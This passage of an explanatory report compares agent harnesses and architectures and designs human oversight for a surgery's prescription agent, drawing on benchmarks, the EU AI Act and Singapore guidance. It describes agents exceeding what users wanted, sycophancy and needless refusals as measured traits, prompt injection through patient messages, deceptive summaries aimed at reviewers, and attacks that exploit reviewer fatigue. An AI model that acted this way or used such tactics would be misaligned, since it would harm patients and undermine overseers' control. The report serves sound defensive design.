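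Wang and colleagues then built a simple harness that let them switch off one feature at a time. Without summaries of older steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success on browser tasks fell from 44% to 5%, because its history overflowed the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. The limit was deliberately low, and the five ordinary harnesses summarised older steps in only 2% to 5% of runs. The effect of removing the written plan depended on the model. GPT-OSS-120B gave up much sooner, and its success on browser tasks fell from 18% to zero, while Qwen's did not change.

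*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and technical tasks. For nine of the models, the average score, which gives credit for partial work, varied by 5 to 9.5 points between harnesses. For Qwen3.8-27B it varied by 39 points, from 25.9 in the harness Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Qwen did badly in Goose partly because it kept calling a tool named "read", which OpenCode has and Goose lacks. Other models in Goose opened the same files through the shell.

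The average scores of stronger models depended less on the harness, as the opposing view predicts. This pattern was weaker for the share of tasks they fully completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but its share of fully completed tasks still varied by 9 points across harnesses, and GLM-5.3's varied by 13.5.

Each combination ran only once, so some of these gaps are due to chance. If outcomes changed between reruns as often as on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, chance alone would put about 4 points between the highest and lowest scores of seven identical harnesses, which is too little to explain the 13.5-point gap. But matching harnesses to models brought only a modest gain. When each model used the harness that had worked best for it on some tasks, the share of other tasks fully completed was about 2.6 points higher than with one harness for all the models.

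### Large and uncertain differences in cost

In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. A task that GLM completed cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. The harness with the shortest instructions was not always the cheapest. At every step, mini-SWE-agent sends 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, while Claude Code sends 16,600. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, because it took 141 steps instead of 104 and had to process the growing history again at each one.

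In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

This ratio is probably too high. Goose's figures work out to about 13,000 tokens per attempt with Qwen 3.6 Plus, or roughly 750 for each of its 18 turns. That seems too low for a harness that resends its instructions and history every turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from its own counter, which gives no breakdown. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode used only about 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose. The tasks and most of the models were different, but that can hardly explain a thirtyfold discrepancy.

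Their record of failures is more informative for anyone supervising an agent. The third harness, OpenHands-SDK, accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 attempts, while the other two never did. OpenCode averaged about two turns per task in which it neither changed a file nor ran a new command while the user waited. Users may therefore need to watch for different problems in two harnesses with the same success rate.

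### ARC-AGI-3 in two setups

The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test setups. In the standard setup, used for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

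| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter raised the scores and also made them hardly depend on how much the model reasoned, whereas in the standard setup they depended heavily on it. On the games that both setups solved, runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, perhaps because the model did not have to reconstruct what it had already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect from keeping the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and condensing its history.

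The newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with the adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). With the newer model, the gap between the best scores in the two setups fell from 37 points to 30. This is weak evidence that better models need less help from the harness, because the best score with the adapter was already 99.9% and had almost no room to rise.

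The result shows how much worse an agent can do when its harness discards what it has already worked out. It isn't evidence that planners or teams of agents are better than a single loop, because the model chooses every move in both setups.

### Small average effects on measured safety

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a harness changes how safe a model appears. Six models answered questions that measured social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). They answered directly, in a ReAct loop, in a multi-agent design and in a map-reduce design, which splits a question into parts, gives them to separate workers and combines the replies. The study included 60,112 scored answers.

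ReAct and the multi-agent design each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points on average, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for calling designs equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because splitting up a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options, an unintended effect that left the workers responding to an open-ended question. Switching between these two formats alone changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points.

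The choice of architecture explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This sounds negligible, but a small share of the variation can hide an effect that matters. Suppose 70% of answers are safe, and one of four designs lowers that rate by 7.3 points. The design then explains

$$\frac{0.073^2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4}}{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.5\%$$

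of the variation, because most of it comes from individual answers being safe or unsafe. An operator would still notice seven more unsafe answers in every hundred. The averages also conceal opposite changes. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Gringras measured models' answers, not the actions of agents with real permissions, so the findings are compatible with CaMeL's success against prompt injection. CaMeL blocks dangerous actions, and a ReAct loop that answers a question about social bias has none to block.

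### When the harness matters more than the model

Among competent harnesses, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. The model accounted for most of the variation in the medical tasks, and in software repair, changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. Liu and Han also cite a benchmark called *Agents' Last Exam*, in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

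Most of the very large effects arose because information or a tool call failed to get through, not because one harness had a better way of making decisions. Hidden reasoning was lost between moves, a long reply was cut off, the history overflowed, or the model asked for a tool under the wrong name. The link to the benchmark can cause the same problem. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test software and 73.4% with a full one. A more capable model may find a way around a missing tool, but it can't use information that the harness never gives it.

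The effect of architecture also depends on the task. A harness can help more when a task is too long for the model's input or requires a browser than when the agent can work from a shell and run tests. Kim and colleagues found that dividing a task among agents can help greatly or do serious harm, depending on whether the task has separable parts. The gaps in Starace's results probably combine a real benefit from structure with the effects of ReAct's browser and the missing reasoning. Repeating the comparison with identical tools and reasoning switched on would show how much of the benefit remains.

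The surgery should therefore not assume that a harness that did well with one model will do well with the next. It could test each combination of harness and model on the surgery's past requests, running every test at least twice. By Liu and Han's calculations, it would need about 445 requests for a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference. With 45, it would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

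These experiments cannot rank the five families of architecture, because every agent in them used a language model to choose its actions. None was a Soar agent, a belief-desire-intention agent or a policy trained from scratch. Starace's planner-then-executor agents could still choose their tools freely after reading untrusted pages, so their scores provide little evidence about a plan that a separate program enforces. The experiments also mainly measured average success, cost and answer quality, so an agent that provably never writes an order without a normal kidney result on file would get no credit for that proof.

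## Choosing a design where people must oversee the agent

An agent can have a high success rate and still be hard to oversee. If the prescription agent sends each order straight to the pharmacy, no clinician can catch a wrong dose before the order goes out.

### Before, during and after an action

People need a proposal they can judge before the agent acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says agents must be able to pause before consequential actions, present structured information to a person, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. At the surgery, a message that reads "Approve this order?" gives the clinician nothing to check. A better message shows the drug, the dose, any change since the last order, the date and value of the kidney result, and any letter that no clinician has read.

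The harness should copy these details directly from the record, because an agent that writes the summary itself may leave out the letter that misled it. The Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to get past reviewers. The request should also be short. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail can delay an operator's decision at a critical moment.

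People need a way to stop the agent mid-task without relying on the model. A typed instruction to stop only adds text to the model's history, whereas removing the agent's access to the ordering system works whatever the model does next. People also need time to intervene, which they don't have if the agent writes and sends an order within a second. If the harness holds every order for an hour, a clinician can cancel it before it is sent.

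A badly timed stop can still leave an order without its warning. To prevent this, Nowaczyk recommends transactions, which would make the harness send both or neither. Nowaczyk also recommends giving each command a unique token so that a restarted agent can't send the same order twice. When a check fails in Nowaczyk's example system, the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and passes the case to a person.

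After a run, investigators need a complete enough record to reconstruct it. The record should contain everything the agent read, every tool call, the versions of the model, harness and rules, and what the reviewer saw and decided. The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, although it may omit what caused an action.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight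 must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

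For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They must suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk of the kind the Act defines.

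These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Companies had been preparing for 2 August 2026 until an amendment postponed the rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A surgery in the EU would first have to work out whether its agent counts as high-risk, and under which annex.

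Article 14 does not prescribe an architecture. A ReAct loop with a suitable harness could satisfy it, while a Soar agent without a stop button might not. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A surgery could train its clinicians, warn them about automation bias and give them every control the article lists, and they might still approve most of the wrong orders.

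### Singapore's framework for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. Users may add their own checkpoints, for instance for purchases above a certain amount. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

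The framework recommends limiting agents through software rather than prompts, for example by making a tool unavailable to an agent instead of telling the agent not to use it. IMDA also advises organisations to audit reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Very quick decisions or very few rejections may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them.

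One of its case studies shows how to allocate oversight. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how much harm a mistake would cause, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Act without an engineer, with regular audits of a sample |
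| 30% | Failed connections, corrections to data mappings | Diagnose and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

The scheme lets engineers focus on a minority of requests, but it depends on correct scores. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. That is true if the agent resets the wrong employee's password, but if a reset gives an attacker access to an account, a second reset can't take back the documents the attacker has copied. The case study reports savings but not error rates, so it can't show whether the tiers are set correctly.

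### How well people review agents' work

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of a surgery's 1,000 draft orders if 30 were wrong. IMDA's override rate is just as hard to interpret unless the organisation knows how many rejections to expect. A better test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

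Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt partway through a session of coding tasks, and only 13.6% refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed. Workload appeared to matter, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

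The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its classifier. A clinician who is responsible for a patient might do much better than 13.6%.

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a different task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people dropped their own answer to follow incorrect AI advice. The rate was 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military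 academy.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more encouraging. It covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The radiologists are a counterexample, so a surgery can't assume its clinicians are immune. It should test them by planting errors in draft orders that cannot reach a pharmacy.

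Whether people catch an agent's error also depends on the kind of error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail. When the code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic tests, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A renewal for a patient with no kidney test would be a similar hidden defect, because nothing about the order looks wrong.

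A clearer display may not be enough to fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in long records of an agent's steps. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Designers should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch, since reviewers' confidence can mislead.

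Even a little extra effort also discourages people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If clinicians can approve an order with one click but must write an explanation to reject it, the surgery is encouraging them to approve.

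Reviewing an agent is demanding even with a good interface. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver must track the agent's goal, plan, current state and earlier actions while judging each new step. Approving a whole plan may suit people better than approving each step. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans probably reflect changed preferences, so the difference is weak evidence that people catch more errors in plans. It does suggest that people read the plans.

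### Why more review can make an agent less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires. After $\ell$ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With $C = 25$, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases and then gets worse until only one dangerous action in five is caught, from the 65th case onwards.

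An automated guard scores 125 proposed actions and sends the riskiest to this reviewer. If the guard sends all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions get through. If it sends only the riskiest 64%, 42% get through, because the reviewer is less tired. If the reviewer's capacity is 50 reviews, the best share to send rises to 72%.

An attacker can exploit a human reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a guard that sends 88% of them for review, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% tires the reviewer less, and the attack doesn't start to work until there are about 100 harmless actions.

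Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and real reviewers make mistakes even when rested. The result follows largely from that assumption, so the percentages are a poor guide to an actual surgery. The decline that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts supports the curve's general shape. But sending reviewers fewer cases helps only if the guard can identify the ones that matter. On Turan's hard examples, it had to send practically every safe action for review to avoid missing any dangerous one.

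### The five families compared

The table describes a typical member of each family. Real products can combine several rows.

| Family | Flexibility | Interpretability | Scalability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single language-model loop | Any observation can change the next step, so the agent can respond to surprises | People can read the trajectory, but the reasoning in it may omit the real cause | New tasks need little engineering, but long histories are costly to reread | Planted text can redirect the agent, and repeated runs may differ |
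| Planner-executor | The agent can do only what the plan foresees, unless it replans | People can inspect the plan before any action takes effect | One plan can serve many similar cases, but planning a one-off task can be expensive | Planted text can't add steps if the planner never reads it, but it can supply false values |
| Cognitive and belief-desire-intention | The agent handles only situations that its rules or plans cover | People can trace each choice to explicit rules and beliefs | Each new domain needs new rules, and exhaustive checking soon becomes slow | Software can prove limits on the agent's choices, but false beliefs still lead to harmful actions |
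| Trained by reinforcement learning | A policy trained from scratch knows one environment, while a language model keeps its broad knowledge | Nobody can read the network as rules, though a decision tree can copy a simple policy | Decisions can be very fast, but training needs many attempts and a reliable reward | A high average score can hide exploitable weaknesses and learned shortcuts |
| Hybrid | The model handles varied input, but strict rules may block legitimate exceptions | People can read why a rule blocked an action, but not always why the model proposed it | A few rules for risky actions cost little, but each connection needs maintenance | Rules still apply when the model is wrong, but only to the harms they describe |

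Planner-executor agents and hybrids with an approval step are easier to oversee before they act, because they have a natural point to pause. Explicit rules help most when a regulator needs to know in advance what an agent will never do. None of the architecture families comes with a working way to stop the agent or a protected log, so the developer has to add both.

### Five questions, in order

A team can choose a design by first considering the action with the worst consequences, then the rest of the agent's work. The order below puts reversibility before task variety because a team that starts with the most flexible agent may later find that it can't control the agent's most dangerous tool.

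If someone can undo an action, the agent can act first while people audit a sample. If not, something has to check the action beforehand, or the team has to make it reversible, for example with a delay. An agent's average performance is a poor guide to whether an action needs that check, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. The surgery's agent can search records and draft orders freely, but no one can reliably undo an order that has reached the patient or a message sent to the patient.

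Software should enforce any rule that people can write down and that it can check from reliable data, such as the requirement for a recent kidney result. If people can write down the whole task, they may not need a language model. IMDA notes that some tasks suit a fixed workflow better than an agent. No short rule can determine whether a hospital letter changes a patient's treatment, so a clinician should decide.

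**Does the agent read untrusted text?** If it does, either the model that reads the text should not choose the next action, or every action it can choose should be harmless. The surgery's agent reads hospital letters and messages from patients. A patient who wants more tablets than the doctor prescribed could type instructions for the agent into the request. The surgery should therefore write the plan itself and let the patient's message supply only the name of the drug.

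The right design depends partly on how varied the tasks are. For thousands of similar cases, people can review one program carefully and reuse it. Varied tasks need a model that can plan or react case by case. Most of the surgery's requests are routine renewals, so a fixed program suits them. For a message such as "I left my tablets in a hotel", a ReAct loop without access to the tool for writing orders could gather the relevant facts and draft a note to a clinician.

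A reviewer needs the knowledge to recognise a mistake, the authority to reject the order and enough time to check it. A receptionist could confirm a patient's address but could not judge whether a dose is safe. If there are more cases than qualified people can review, the team has to improve the automated checks, hire more reviewers or let the agent do less.

For the surgery, the answers lead to a hybrid design. A fixed program handles renewals, a separate model without tools reads the letters, software blocks any order that breaks a written rule, and clinicians review the orders that a checker flags. The remaining problem is how many orders the checker should flag.

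### How many wrong orders get through

Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 orders a day and gets 30 wrong. If clinicians review every draft and catch 60% of the errors, 12 wrong orders go out. Now suppose a checker flags 150 drafts containing 24 of the errors, and clinicians review only those. With fewer drafts to review, they catch 90% of the 24 errors and miss 2.4. The 6 unflagged errors also go out, for a total of 8.4 wrong orders a day.

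In general, if the agent makes $E$ errors, the checker flags a share $f$ of them, and reviewers catch a share $c$ of the flagged errors, then the number that get through is

$$E\,(1 - fc)$$

Reviewing only the flagged cases is better when $fc$ exceeds the share of errors that reviewers would catch if they looked at every case. If $c = 0.9$ and full review catches 60% of errors, the checker has to flag more than two thirds of the errors, or more than 20 of the 30.

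| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review all 1,000 drafts and catch 60% | 18 | 12 |
| Checker flags 24 errors, clinicians catch 90% | 21.6 | 8.4 |
| Checker flags 20 errors, clinicians catch 90% | 18 | 12 |
| Checker flags 24 errors, clinicians catch 70% | 16.8 | 13.2 |

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that a lighter workload raises the catch rate from 60% to 90%. Reviewing only the flagged drafts certainly reduces the workload. At one minute per draft, it takes clinicians two and a half hours a day, compared with 16 hours and 40 minutes for all 1,000 drafts. Reviewing all 1,000 in two and a half hours would leave nine seconds for each.

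The checker might also change how clinicians treat the drafts it doesn't flag. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, states in its full title that selective prediction, in which the system withholds its output when it is uncertain, also increases false negatives. If the surgery's clinicians assume that unflagged orders are safe, they may stop noticing problems in those orders during their other work.

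The surgery also has to know how many errors the checker misses, which clinicians can't learn by reviewing only flagged drafts. They could also audit 50 of the 850 unflagged drafts each day. If 6 of the 850 are wrong and clinicians still catch 90% of the errors they see, they will find about one error every three days. If the checker deteriorates and misses 15 errors a day, they will find about four every five days. The surgery would notice the change, but only after several days of extra mistakes. The checker would be more likely to miss errors if it shared the agent's misreadings, as the earlier verifier calculation showed.

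Even 8.4 wrong orders a day would be too many for a surgery to accept. The most direct way to reduce that number is to prevent errors before review. If a firm rule blocks 10 of the 30 wrong drafts, and the checker and clinicians catch the same share of the remaining 20, the number of wrong orders that get through falls to 5.6 a day.

### The case against strict designs

Strict designs leave the hardest cases to people. The surgery's clinicians would stop seeing most routine renewals and review only the 150 drafts that a program flagged as suspicious, 126 of which would be correct. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a long-standing concern that people who rarely do an automated task lose the practice they need when the machine fails. One interviewee felt that relying on AI was already making their coding skills rusty. The same loss of skill at the surgery would lower the 90% catch rate the calculation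 depends on. If the rate fell to 75%, the checker would have no advantage over reviewing everything.

People may also evade controls that slow them down. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem with sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of the computer. They are safe, but each new capability needs configuring, and tasks that require network access break the isolation.

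If the agent blocks a patient's drug order at the surgery, a receptionist with a queue of patients might paste the patient's letter into a public chatbot and ask a busy doctor to sign whatever it suggests. The agent's log would show a correctly blocked order, and nobody would have a record of how the patient got the drug. A looser design could therefore be safer if people would use it but avoid a stricter one.

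To solve this, Anthropic replaced most permission prompts with the classifier. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because the classifier mistook a vague request for permission. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. An order for medicine needs at least as careful a review.

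According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Relying on interruptions can work for a programmer who is watching the screen and can restore an earlier version of a file, but it wouldn't protect a patient if the agent sent an order while the clinician was with somebody else.

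The surgery can reduce these problems by removing approvals for searches and drafts but keeping them for flagged orders. It can also count how often clinicians overrule each rule and rewrite the rules that mostly block good orders. It should compare the agent's log with the pharmacy's list of orders, because a growing number of orders missing from the log would suggest that staff are bypassing the agent.
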